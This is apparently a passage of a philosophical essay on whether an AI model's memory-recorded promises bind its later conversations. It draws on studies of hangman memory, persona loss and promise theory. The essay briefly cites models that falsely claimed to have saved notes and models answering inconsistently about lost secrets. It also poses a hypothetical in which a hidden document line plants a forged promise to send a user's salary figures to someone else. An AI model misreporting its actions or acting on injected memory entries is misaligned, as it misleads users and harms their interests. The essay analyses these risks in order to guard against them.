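The weaker step in Grünbaum's argument is the inference that reading a note means reconsidering the decision. A man who finds "milk" on his own shopping list may have to work out which kind he meant, but he doesn't reconsider whether to buy it. Shelby has to weigh his notes because he cannot trust them. When a reader can trust a note, Ferrero's account of the division of deliberative labor applies, and the record can stand in for a fresh decision.

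Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, measured how much people rely on reminders to keep track of their intentions. They had 320 students judge whether strings of letters were real words. As a delayed task, the students also had to press the spacebar and type the second word of a memorized pair (MANOR, for example) whenever the first word (DUNE) appeared. Before any of these first words appeared, the researchers interrupted the students several times to ask what they were thinking about. In the second of two rounds, students who expected a fully reliable on-screen reminder reported thinking about the delayed task in about 15% of these checks, compared with about 40% for students who expected no reminder.

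The students who expected a reminder completed the delayed task 76% of the time when it appeared, but only 15% of the time when the researchers withheld it. Students who had never expected a reminder completed the task 29% of the time. People evidently stop keeping an intention in mind, at least in part, when they trust something else to store it.

Grünbaum could reply that these students kept the part that matters, the readiness to act, and that the reminder supplied only the content. All of them had passed a quiz on the instructions, so they knew what the yellow words at the top of the screen were for. A stranger who sat down in front of "DUNE – MANOR" would be in Shelby's position.

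That reply suggests what an assistant would need, and the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described something close to it in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the address before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. He relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also wrote the address down because he had endorsed it, though they were less sure that belief requires this. Their example concerns belief, and a commitment has to do more than inform, but Shelby lacks the automatic endorsement that Otto gives his notes.

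Developers could train a model to endorse entries in this way, so that it acts on a recorded promise without reconsidering whether to keep it. The weights would hold a general readiness to keep recorded promises, and the entry would supply the particular promise. This looks much like a standing state becoming active, because the entry has no effect until the software retrieves it, and it then directs the reply without a new decision. Grünbaum's conclusion is compatible with this, since he says that reminders and calendars are insufficient where the internal memory for intentions is totally absent.

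Such a readiness has a drawback that also affects people. They can carry out intentions that they no longer need to, which psychologists call commission errors (Mello, Matos and Albuquerque, 2024, *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*).

### Keeping a secret word

Hangman gives some evidence of what a note can do for a model. The host picks a secret word, and the other player guesses letters. A model playing host can pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but chat software normally discards that reasoning before the next turn, so the model has to answer the second guess without access to the word.

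Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a short proof that this cannot work in general. Let H be the visible conversation so far, x the player's next guess and y the reply. An assistant with no private memory draws its reply from a distribution that depends only on what both sides can see:

y ~ π(· | H, x).

Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", so the secret could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the player guesses "a". If the word is "jazz", the host must reveal the "a", and if it is "fuzz", the host must say there is none. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the distribution of replies is also the same, and it cannot be right for both words.

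The proof applies only to a host that could have picked either word. A host that always picked "jazz" would need no memory, because it could work out its choice again at every turn. Likewise, if Thursday's assistant had no entry but found the error again by reading the attached application, it would be agreeing with Monday's assistant, not keeping a promise.

To test real models, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied it into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was one of five words that fitted the clues, including the revealed word. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among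 four open-weight models, each of which played 50 games per method and task.

| What the model had | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| A private note it rewrote when it chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note the software made it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

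The existing memory systems save and search what the two sides have said, and the host never said the secret. Such a system could have stored Monday's promise to Mara, which the assistant made openly, but not a decision the assistant never wrote down, such as which of two conflicting budget lines it took to be wrong.

The private notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens, and they worked much better when the software required an update than when the model decided when to write. The same requirement would presumably have helped the models in *Empty Commitments* that falsely claimed to have saved things.

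In hangman, then, a note could keep the choice of word fixed. Unlike Shelby, the models did not treat their own notes as messages of unknown origin, partly because their instructions explained what the note was for. But nothing in the game gives the host a reason to switch words, so the test does not show that a written choice would hold against a competing request. The test also took place entirely within single conversations.

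### A show of continuity

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, is more pessimistic about notes. He argues that an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time only if its memory, goals, ability to correct itself, style and positions, and role all hold together. In his view, current assistants have "theatrical memory", in which software replays stored notes to a model that has not absorbed them, so the model appears to remember. Natangelo, a physician, compares this to Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients can talk fluently but cannot hold on to new experiences, and may fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

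His condition on goals comes close to describing a kept promise. The system has to maintain a declared objective across sessions until it completes or explicitly revises it, and it has to acknowledge any revision and record the new objective. He lists re-promising without acknowledgment among the symptoms of theatrical memory. Thursday's assistant would show this symptom if it shortened the summary, noticed the mismatched total at the end, and told Mara, "Next time I'll start with the budget", as if nobody had said so before. An assistant that took the entry as its own commitment would have to mention Monday when it said this.

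Natangelo offers a conceptual framework without experiments, thresholds or a scoring procedure. Observers could check for many of his symptoms, so the list is useful even to someone who doubts his theory. His claim that larger models and better retrieval can't eliminate the symptoms is harder to accept. In the hangman games, a short text that the software replayed every turn did keep a choice fixed, at least for the better models. If an assistant met all five conditions with the help of notes, calling its memory theatrical would imply that something was missing behind the behavior, and Natangelo would need an argument like Grünbaum's to show what it was.

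### Entries that are false, missing or condensed

Suppose the assistant promised nothing on Monday. Mara said, "I'll have to sort out the budget error first," and the model that wrote the entry attributed her remark to the assistant. On Thursday, an assistant trained to honor recorded promises opens with the budget, as if the promise were real, and nobody is worse off. But if a line hidden in a document had led the software to store "Promised to send Mara's salary figures to her co-applicant", the same training would incline the assistant to send them, against Mara's interests.

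An assistant trained to act on its notes without reconsidering them responds to the text of a note, so it will keep a forged promise as faithfully as a genuine one. This is the strongest reply to the idea that training can supply what a note lacks.

People also misremember. Someone who wrongly thinks she promised to feed a neighbor's cat will feel just as bound as if she had, but the false memory doesn't create an obligation, which depends on what she actually said to the neighbor. Similarly, an entry combined with a trained readiness might put Thursday's assistant into a state that works like commitment, but the entry is only evidence about whether anyone owes Mara anything.

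People and assistants differ here only in degree, but the difference is large. A person's sense of having promised usually comes from an actual promise, and other people cannot easily create that sense in her. Mara, an employer's software or a badly worded summary can change what an assistant finds in its notes on Thursday. Clark and Chalmers's doubtful condition that Otto must have endorsed the information before it went into the notebook would exclude the forged entry.

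A developer could build that condition in by linking each recorded promise to the passage it came from and having ordinary code confirm that the assistant wrote that passage before supplying the entry to the model. Keeping commitments in a separate ledger would make this easier. Checking where an entry came from does not require the assistant to reconsider whether to keep the promise, so the check would preserve the stability that Grünbaum cares about. If the assistant learned that Monday's conversation contained no such promise and acted on the entry anyway, it would be treating the entry as an order rather than as a record of its own promise.

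In the opposite case, the assistant made the promise but there is no stored note of it. The capture step may have missed it, or the assistant may have said it saved a note when it hadn't. On Thursday, Mara gets her shortened summary and writes, "You promised to start with the budget error, didn't you?"

A friend who had forgotten might say "Oh, of course" when Mara's question reminded her. On Grünbaum's account, she still had the commitment in a standing state but failed to remember it in time. The assistant has nothing to recall, so Mara's question gives it new information. It could reasonably answer that it has no record of Monday's conversation but will look at the budget now.

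The hangman study suggests that it might not answer so carefully. When the larger of two OpenAI open-weight models had lost its secret word, it often said yes to several of the candidates. The smaller one usually said no to all of them, including the word it had just revealed in another branch. If Mara asked models like these about the promise, their answers would not depend on what happened on Monday. One like the larger model would tell her that it had promised, and it would say the same to a user who had invented the promise. One like the smaller model would deny a promise that she could still read in her chat history.

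In the third case, the software condenses the promise to "Mara prefers to see budget errors first", as products that fold conversations into a running summary could easily do. On Thursday, the assistant may still see the mismatched total, remark that she likes to hear about budget problems first, and explain the error. But the entry has lost nearly everything that made it a promise. It now describes Mara and no longer records that the assistant undertook anything. The assistant has to weigh this preference against others, such as one for short replies. It also can't fulfill a preference once and be done, so next spring it may still open with the budget when she asks about her vacation spending. If it doesn't, it has misjudged what she likes, but it hasn't broken a promise.

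*Beyond Deliberation*, another conference abstract, argues that something similar happens in people. Memory keeps reworking an intention between the times a person thinks about it. The value she attaches to it and its emotional tone change, and its content grows more abstract. Someone who set out to get one particular job may find months later that she intends a certain kind of career. She would now accept a comparable job elsewhere, which her original plan excluded, although she never reconsidered that plan.

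The condensed entry changes in the same way. The original promise ruled out shortening the summary before mentioning the error in the grant application. The preference in the condensed entry would be satisfied if the assistant mentioned some other budget error first, and a request for brevity might override it. So human memory preserves commitments less faithfully than Grünbaum's examples suggest, and the loss of detail does not by itself show that notes are worse. But Mara's friend would probably still know that she had promised something, while the assistant could not learn this from the condensed entry alone.

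The preference does work better if Mara has already corrected the total. An assistant that takes the entry literally will find no error and say nothing, whereas one with a recorded promise might bring up a problem that no longer exists.

### Measuring how firmly an assistant holds to a promise

We can judge a commitment by what someone will put up with or give up to keep it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) turns this into a test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. An experimenter chooses a goal, changes the limits under which the system works, and watches whether the system adapts its approach so that it still does as well as those limits allow. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability meta-reflection and argues that a system has a commitment if and only if it has this ability to some degree. The test does not require finding beliefs or intentions inside a model,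 which he thinks researchers will be unable to do for the foreseeable future.

His main example is veganism. One person avoids animal products but will eat them when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or out of politeness. Another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All are committed, to different degrees. If F(s) is the set of conditions under which a system s fails, then s has a stronger commitment than t when

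F(s) ⊊ F(t),

that is, when s fails only under conditions that also defeat t, and t fails under at least one more.

An assistant that forgets the budget only in very long conversations holds to its promise more firmly than one that also forgets it whenever its instructions ask for brevity. A third assistant that copes with long conversations but gives in to every urgent request can't be ranked against either, because its failures are of a different kind. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and claims only a partial ordering. The definition also treats failure as all or nothing, but real models raise a matter in only some runs, so an experimenter would first have to decide how many misses count as failure.

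He also distinguishes a weak commitment from a firm commitment to a goal with exceptions. Two people eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that survival is a fair exception. Better self-control would change what the first does but not what the second does. For Mara's assistant, the goal has to include the exceptions from the start. If an experimenter defines the goal as "raise the budget error first", an assistant that keeps raising the error after Mara has fixed it will count as steadfast.

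Because the experimenter chooses the goal, the test measures how robustly a system pursues it, not how the system came to have it. A nurse who checks bed four during a power cut is following the handover sheet very firmly. An assistant that resisted every pressure to abandon a forged promise would also score well. The test can distinguish treating a note as information from treating it as an instruction or a commitment, but an inherited instruction and the assistant's own commitment could get identical scores.

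How the assistant responds to its own failures is better evidence on that point. Fleig-Goldstein quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person who falls short must be ready to criticize herself or accept criticism, and "prepared to do better". Being prepared to do better matters because assistants apologize so readily. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized when the user pointed it out, and drew another. He also notes that dogs look just as guilty when they have done nothing and merely expect a scolding as when they have stolen food.

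To apply Bilgrami's standard, a researcher could let Thursday's assistant skip the budget, have Mara complain, and ignore how the apology is worded. The assistant would do better if it raised the error at once, asked whether she had already submitted the application, and saved an entry about the lapse. The researcher would then need a third conversation, with a new promise to keep, to see whether the entry made any difference. If the assistant saved nothing on Thursday, it could repeat both the lapse and the apology.

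## Whether the later conversation must be the same agent

Thursday's assistant can treat a missed promise as one it broke only if it made the promise. In "I'll raise the budget error before anything else", "I" refers to the speaker, and a promise puts an obligation on whoever makes it. If a colleague tells Mara that the finance officer will check her budget, the finance officer owes her nothing until he agrees. If Thursday's conversation is a different agent from Monday's, then Monday's assistant, like the colleague, was speaking for someone else, and Thursday's assistant owes Mara nothing until it agrees.

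### One agent cannot give another's word

Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti defined messages between software agents by the commitments they create. Their rules let one agent ask for another's commitment but not impose it. In their 2002 version, a request gives the receiving agent only a "precommitment", which becomes a commitment if that agent accepts. Under such rules, if the assistant in a later conversation counts as a different agent, a promise made for it in an earlier conversation would be only a proposal that it could refuse.

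The computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004, while working on software that maintains computers without central control. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), he states the theory's basic principle as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." He thinks attempts to get around this principle explain almost all the errors in systems made of agents.

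He uses the word "promise" much more broadly than usual. In his sense, a door handle promises to open a door, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) states that a promise is neither a guarantee nor an obligation. The principle is about what can determine an agent's behavior. It does not show who owes what to whom, although the moral rule about the finance officer is similar.

When several agents have to cooperate, Burgess uses conditional promises. He writes +b | c for a promise of b on condition c. A bookseller who uses a courier promises the customer a book if the courier delivers it, and also tells the customer that it has accepted the courier's help. The courier makes its own promise to deliver. In Mara's case, the honest version of Monday's sentence would be

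Monday's conversation → Mara: +b | c,

where b is "you will hear about the budget error first" and c is "Thursday's conversation acts on the entry". Monday's conversation could also promise to write the entry, since that is within its power. But nobody is in the courier's place, because Thursday's conversation does not exist on Monday and cannot promise c. Developers could partly fill the gap by training the model to act on recorded promises, so that every future conversation is disposed in advance to do its part.

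### Five candidates for "I"

Whether Monday's assistant spoke for another agent depends on what "I" picked out. There are at least five candidates:

- the model, meaning the weights that serve every user
- the single conversation, meaning the model as it runs on one exchange
- the character, meaning the helpful assistant with a name and a manner that the model plays
- the series of Mara's conversations that share one memory
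- the service, meaning the company's product with its software, stored data and staff

Mara probably had none of these in mind. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that telling them apart takes more knowledge of how companies deliver AI than most users have, so someone who says a reply "sounds like Claude" is not referring to a particular technical level. Mara may recognize the manner on Thursday without knowing whether she is talking to whatever made the promise.

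The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to something virtual that is tied to a thread of conversation. To avoid claiming that it has a mind, he credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has whenever its behavior can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this standard is easy to meet, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment meets it.

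*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's argument that the interlocutor in a conversation with an AI is a thread. He rejects the model because it is an abstract mathematical function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the hardware because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip serves many users at once. The model as it runs on one conversation is a better candidate, but a product may send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one that reasons at length, and the user would not normally think the interlocutor had changed. A thread can include both models because it is a series of such runs, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before.

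Beckmann and Butlin object to that last step. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later ones, and these results contain more information than the words do. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote any of the line, and it steered the wording toward that ending, much as an intention would. If a different model took over halfway, it would have only the words, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation handled by two models probably contains two minds in succession. When the same model moves to another server, it rereads the transcript and recomputes almost exactly the same states, so they think the original mind can survive the move.

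If they are right, reopening Monday's conversation with the same model would rebuild nearly all the states it had when it made the promise, while starting a new conversation with only the memory entry "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first" would rebuild almost none of them.

### Birch's doctor

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is a lasting interlocutor even within one conversation, and calls the impression of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Ten exchanges may run on ten implementations in ten data centers, connected only by the transcript. He compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Nobody would accept a doctor's assurance that, because her successor would read her detailed transcripts, patients would in effect have the same doctor at every visit. Birch grants that each run could reconstruct beliefs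 and desires that fit the transcript, but he thinks these would vary too much between runs to make up a single individual.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum essay, replies with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart. The cart also runs on many machines, but people don't conclude that it doesn't exist. The essay also argues that Birch's doctors are too different because they have different brains and lives, whereas successive runs of a model have the same weights and the same text. A closer comparison would be a doctor whose brain is reset to the same state and who has had the same experiences.

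In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue, against Birch, that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any model. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that something has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behavior more efficiently and reliably than any other description.

Keeling and Street test this view on two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The queen's wishes help predict what happens in the game. But the players' own wishes predict it just as well, and also cover the moments when someone drops out of character to argue about the rules, so the simplest account has two minds, not four. With an assistant, they find no coherent mind behind the character that could explain its behavior instead. They also compare assistants with Wilson,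 the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wants, because the ball never responds, whereas two users can check their predictions about an assistant against its responses.

They argue that the character exists in the conversation, so several models can sustain it in turn. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a pirate whose name and reputation pass from one man to the next.

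Keeling and Street claim only that their view is plausible if Dennett's is, and many philosophers think that having a mind requires more than predictable behavior. Their argument also covers continuity within a conversation. They regard a character that exists only as a possibility in the weights as a potential mind until some conversation realizes it. Birch's doctor is therefore a better picture of Thursday than of the later messages on Monday. Each run in Monday's conversation has the same weights and the whole history, while Thursday's conversation has those weights and one line from the file.

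### What is there on Thursday

| Candidate | Does it exist on both days? | Could it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, unless the company replaces it | Only through a conversation that receives the entry |
| Single conversation | Monday's still exists if Mara has not deleted it, but Thursday's is new | Only if Mara goes back to it |
| Character | Yes, as a recognizable type | Only through a conversation that receives the entry |
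| Series sharing one memory | Yes, if memory is on and the entry survives | Yes, if the software retrieves the entry |
| Service | Yes | Yes, through its software or its staff |

The character is more real than the word suggests, because it has an identifiable basis inside a model. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal states. In all three, the direction along which the states varied most ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the ordinary assistant, to roles like demon and nomad. Mara will meet the same character again on Thursday, but so will every other user. Neither the character's profile nor the model's weights contain anything about her budget. If either were the promisor, it would owe something to every user to whom the assistant had ever said "I'll", nearly always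 with no record of the promise.

The series of conversations that share one memory best fits how Mara probably thinks of her assistant. Chalmers's definition doesn't cover this series, because the software gives Thursday's conversation a short memory entry instead of Monday's history. We could loosen the definition so that one conversation succeeds another whenever it receives text derived from the earlier one. But then Mara could remove Monday's conversation from the series by deleting an entry, and a forged entry could add a conversation that never happened.

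The service is the only candidate that certainly lasts from Monday to Thursday. It is an odd thing for "I" to refer to, because it includes parts, such as the company's billing software, that nobody thinks were considering Mara's grant application. But it resembles the institutions that people already hold to promises made by staff who have since left.

### Two promises at once

Suppose that on Monday evening, while the conversation about the budget is still open on her laptop, Mara asks the assistant on her phone about letters of support. One is missing, but she has to go, so the assistant writes, "When you come back to the application, I'll start with the missing letter before anything else." Thursday's conversation receives an entry from each of Monday's conversations, and it can't put both tasks first.

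Promise theory has a definition for this. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) calls two promises from one agent incompatible if they cannot both be realized at the same time. An agent can still make them, but others then have reason to trust it less. *A process algebra based framework for promise theory* (2007) writes x # y when promises x and y conflict, and lets an agent that has already made the promises in a set S add a new promise y only if

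¬(x # y) for every x in S.

Each agent is responsible for following this rule itself, so whether anyone broke it on Monday depends on what counts as the agent. If each conversation is a separate agent, two agents each made one harmless promise. If the agent is the series of conversations or the service, one agent contradicted itself within an hour.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and asks whether seventeen running copies of Claude are one agent or seventeen. By this principle, Monday evening's two conversations would probably count as two agents, since each had its own plan for how Thursday should begin. The principle gives no clear answer for Thursday's conversation, which inherits both plans and has to give up one.

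A developer could prevent the clash without settling any of this. The developer could require every conversation to register a promise in one shared ledger before making it, and ordinary code could reject any promise that conflicts with one already there. The software would then treat all of Mara's conversations as a single party bound by the promises in the ledger.

Suppose instead that on Monday the assistant made only the promise about the budget, and that on Thursday Mara opens two new conversations. Both receive the entry. They can't both be identical to Monday's assistant, because they aren't identical to each other, and nothing favors one over the other. If the promise bound only an agent identical to the promisor, opening the second conversation would release both from it. It makes more sense that either may keep the promise and that Mara needs to hear about the error only once.

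### Commitments and later selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used imaginary cases of people dividing in two to argue that psychological connectedness, not identity, is what matters in survival. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. The overlapping chains that these links form also matter. Connectedness comes in degrees and can weaken over a long life. Parfit sometimes speaks of a person's "later selves" when the links have weakened a good deal.

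Section 110 of the book applies this to commitments. If a man of seventy has few links to the twenty-year-old who made a promise, Parfit thinks we can reasonably regard him as less strongly bound by it. He adds that someone can easily promise to help you and all your later selves, just as she can promise to help your children. But if she promises that she and all her later selves will help you, one can object that she can commit only her present self, for much the same reason that she can't commit other people, so that Burgess's principle applies within a single life.

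Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard him as someone else if he loses his ideals. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks the wife may understandably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

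For an assistant, the number of connections between conversations depends on what the software carries over, which could be the whole Monday transcript or a single entry. If the strength of a commitment depends on the strength of the connections, a conversation that receives only the entry is hardly bound at all, and a company could weaken every promise its assistants make by shrinking their memory. Parfit was writing about how people change with age, and it would be strange to extend the same excuse to a product whose maker chose how much it forgets.

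In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit that people are unified for practical reasons, whatever the metaphysical facts. A person has only one body, so even if the two halves of her brain wanted different things, she would have to settle the conflict and act as one agent. The same holds over time, because most of what people care about takes longer than a moment. Someone who starts writing a book has to regard the person who will finish it as herself.

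Conversations with an assistant don't share a body in this way, so two of them can write different replies to Mara at the same moment without having to agree. The pressure Korsgaard describes appears only where they have to share something, such as a file both can edit or the opening of Thursday's reply, which can begin with only one thing. Even there, the software could resolve the conflict by keeping the newer entry, without any agent making a decision. For Korsgaard, an agent's unity comes from deliberating about what to do, so her argument gives little support to the idea that the conversations are one agent.

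### Could keeping promises make the agent?

Michael Bratman, whose theory of plans explains why people stick to earlier decisions, has also argued that plans are part of what makes someone the same person over time. Lasting plans and policies create and maintain links between a person's actions at different times, so they provide some of the continuity that older theories attributed to memory.

If this also holds for assistants, then an assistant that raises the budget error on Thursday because of Monday's promise would help make the two conversations parts of one agent. But the promise was supposed to bind Thursday's assistant because that assistant was already the agent that had made the promise.

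This circle is partly an old problem about definitions. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler objected to John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person. Butler argued that people can remember only their own experiences, so the idea of memory already assumes identity. Parfit, following Sydney Shoemaker, answered with the concept of quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience need not have been one's own. He also described quasi-intentions, which can be about another person's actions. With these concepts we can describe the link between Monday's plan and Thursday's act without first deciding whether one agent or two were involved.

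The other part of the circle concerns obligation, and new concepts don't remove it. Suppose Thursday's assistant ignores the entry and goes straight to the summary. If keeping the promise is what would have made it the same agent as Monday's, then it is a different agent and has broken no promise. On this view no one could ever break the promise, so it would not bind anyone.

People avoid this difficulty because they have many other links to their past. A friend who forgets to return a book is still the person who borrowed it, because thousands of memories, habits and plans unrelated to the book connect her to that person. An assistant might avoid it in the same way if it had carried over Mara's deadlines, the way she likes drafts marked up and a dozen unfinished tasks. The missed promise would then be a lapse by the same agent that made it. If the entry about the budget is the only thing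 Thursday's conversation has from Monday, nothing else connects the two conversations.

Natangelo, whose Narrative Continuity Test lists conditions for remaining the same interlocutor, suggests a different solution. He argues that to speak as someone is to take on continuing commitments about memory, goals and role, and that users of a product presented as a persistent assistant are owed the upkeep of those commitments. On this view, the company took on the agent's unity as an obligation when it offered Mara an assistant that remembers her, so that unity doesn't depend on what happens on Thursday. But this makes the promise the company's rather than the assistant's.

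### Honoring promises one did not make

Perhaps the later conversation doesn't need to be the same agent as the earlier one to be bound by its promises. People often have to honor commitments that someone else made. An executor pays a dead person's debts out of the estate. A new head of department normally honors leave that her predecessor approved. The United States was still paying a Civil War pension in 2020, when the last recipient, a veteran's daughter, died. The Soviet government repudiated the tsar's foreign debts in 1918, but creditors kept pressing their claims, and in the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France a settlement.

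In the two government cases, the official who signed is dead, but the state that promised, or one that claims to be its continuation, still exists. Identity still matters there, but it is the identity of an institution. The executor, by contrast, is a separate agent who takes on the duty by accepting a role, and the role limits what she inherits. If a painter dies with a portrait half finished, his executor may have to return the deposit, but she does not have to finish the painting.

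Neither case shows that a written record is enough to create a duty. A stranger who found the order book on a train would owe the painter's customers nothing. The executor has a duty because she accepted an office that gives her control over the painter's property, and the head of department has one because she holds the post that granted the leave.

Thursday's conversation is closer to the head of department than to the stranger, because the same company runs it in the same role, for the same person, and gives it the record. It might be closer still to a shop assistant who pays a refund on Thursday that a colleague promised a customer on Monday. The customer needs no theory of how the two employees are connected. The shop let the first employee speak for it, so her promise committed the shop. As a rule about obligations, Burgess's principle therefore needs an exception for agents authorized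 to speak for someone else. Burgess could instead describe the refund as the shop's own promise, together with each employee's promise to follow its policy.

The comparison has weak points. The second employee took the job knowing what it involved, whereas the assistant in Thursday's conversation accepted nothing and at most has training that inclines it to act as if it had. It is also unclear whether the company authorized what the assistant said on Monday, the way a shop authorizes refunds. What the company owes Mara if nobody mentions the budget is a separate question. But she could hear about the error first on Thursday, and be right to expect that, even if no single agent lasted from Monday to Thursday.

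Some of what a promise normally provides would still be missing. A head of department who overlooks the leave has failed in her job, but she has not broken her word, because she never gave it. The same is true of Thursday's conversation if it is only a successor.

### "Not for me"

A successor can honor an undertaking only if she sees that it belongs to her post. Researchers have started to measure whether assistants stay the same agent in this sense. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, ask an assistant in each session to describe who it is, its commitments and its goals, and then calculate a persistence score,

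P = 1/(D − 1) × Σ max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (m + ε)).

Here D is the number of sessions, Fₜ is the description from session t, d is the distance between two descriptions, m is the largest distance between any two descriptions in the set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means the descriptions hardly change from one session to the next compared with the largest difference in the set. The formula needs many sessions. With only Monday and Thursday, m is the distance between those two descriptions, so even a trivial change of wording would bring the score close to 0.

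A good score also would not show that the assistant acts on what it recites. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that agents can describe themselves convincingly even when their stated constraints do not affect what they do. Thursday's assistant might list the promise among its commitments when asked and still begin with the summary.

An assistant can also mistake its earlier words for someone else's, even with those words in view. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied this after it happened by accident. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran continuously on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as a third party. It also denied that it could reach its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Just before, the agent had been handling "heartbeats",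 automatic messages that prompt it to check whether anything needs doing.

The persona was lost because of a fault in how the software resumed a conversation. The software included the description of Paul when a session started but left it out on every later turn, although the conversation history was still there. In one check, the standing instructions shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but nothing went wrong in 46 trials, including a replay of the original conversation, in which the software kept supplying the description as part of the standing instructions.

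He then ran this as an experiment on the same model. Some sessions received Paul's description on every turn, and others received it only on the first. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. None of the 20 sessions that always had the description failed, but 37 of the 40 that received it only on the first turn did, by ignoring the user, not recognizing the channel or disowning Paul. Among those 40, all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

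The conversation history could sometimes keep the model acting as Paul without the description. When a conversation full of Paul's personality, instead of a heartbeat, came before the greeting, the model did not disown him in any of 20 sessions. In a follow-up test, Fraile Navarro restored the description at the greeting, which prevented the failure in all 20 sessions, including ten in which he also removed a hint that the channel was Discord.

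When the agent failed, he corrected it as the original user had, by telling it that he was reading its messages on Discord. This brought back normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. In one of the others, the agent described the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul and said it was "not for me". Fraile Navarro also asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, and most of the others answered that they were Claude, the model's default identity. All 17 agents that had kept the description throughout answered as Paul.

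These counts come from one model and one software setup, whose makers later fixed the fault. The heartbeats differed from the human conversations in content as well as in being automatic, so the study can't separate the two effects. Fraile Navarro also changed how he coded the answers about identity after the coders disagreed, although the original coding gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. All of this happened inside single resumed conversations, and Paul had not promised anything that the experiment could test.

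Mara is unlikely to encounter this fault if she uses a standard assistant under its own name, because it would fall back on the identity she was talking to. The risk is greater if her department has built its own assistant on Claude and called it Grant Helper. On Thursday the model might receive the entry "Grant Helper promised Mara to raise the budget error first" without the instructions that identify it as Grant Helper. It could then help her with the summary without mentioning the error, because it takes the promise to be another assistant's.

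## Who can cancel an assistant's promise

Suppose Thursday's assistant recognizes Monday's promise as its own, but Mara is working in a chat she shares with her department. Before she arrives, the head of the department writes, "Skip the budget, finance will handle it." If the assistant treats the memory entry as an inherited instruction, it only has to decide which instruction to follow. Developers usually have a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same person, and an instruction from someone with more authority override both.

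If the entry records a promise, Mara can cancel it because the assistant made the promise to her. The head of department normally cannot, despite having a higher rank, just as a manager cannot excuse Mara's friend from a dinner the friend promised her.

The difference between a new instruction and a release from a promise is easy to miss when Mara is the only user, because she gives the instructions and is also the person the assistant made the promise to. If she writes "Never mind the budget", her message works as both. But a message can be a new instruction without being a release if someone else writes it, or if Mara asks for something that would override an earlier instruction but isn't thinking of the promise.

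### Why the promisee can release

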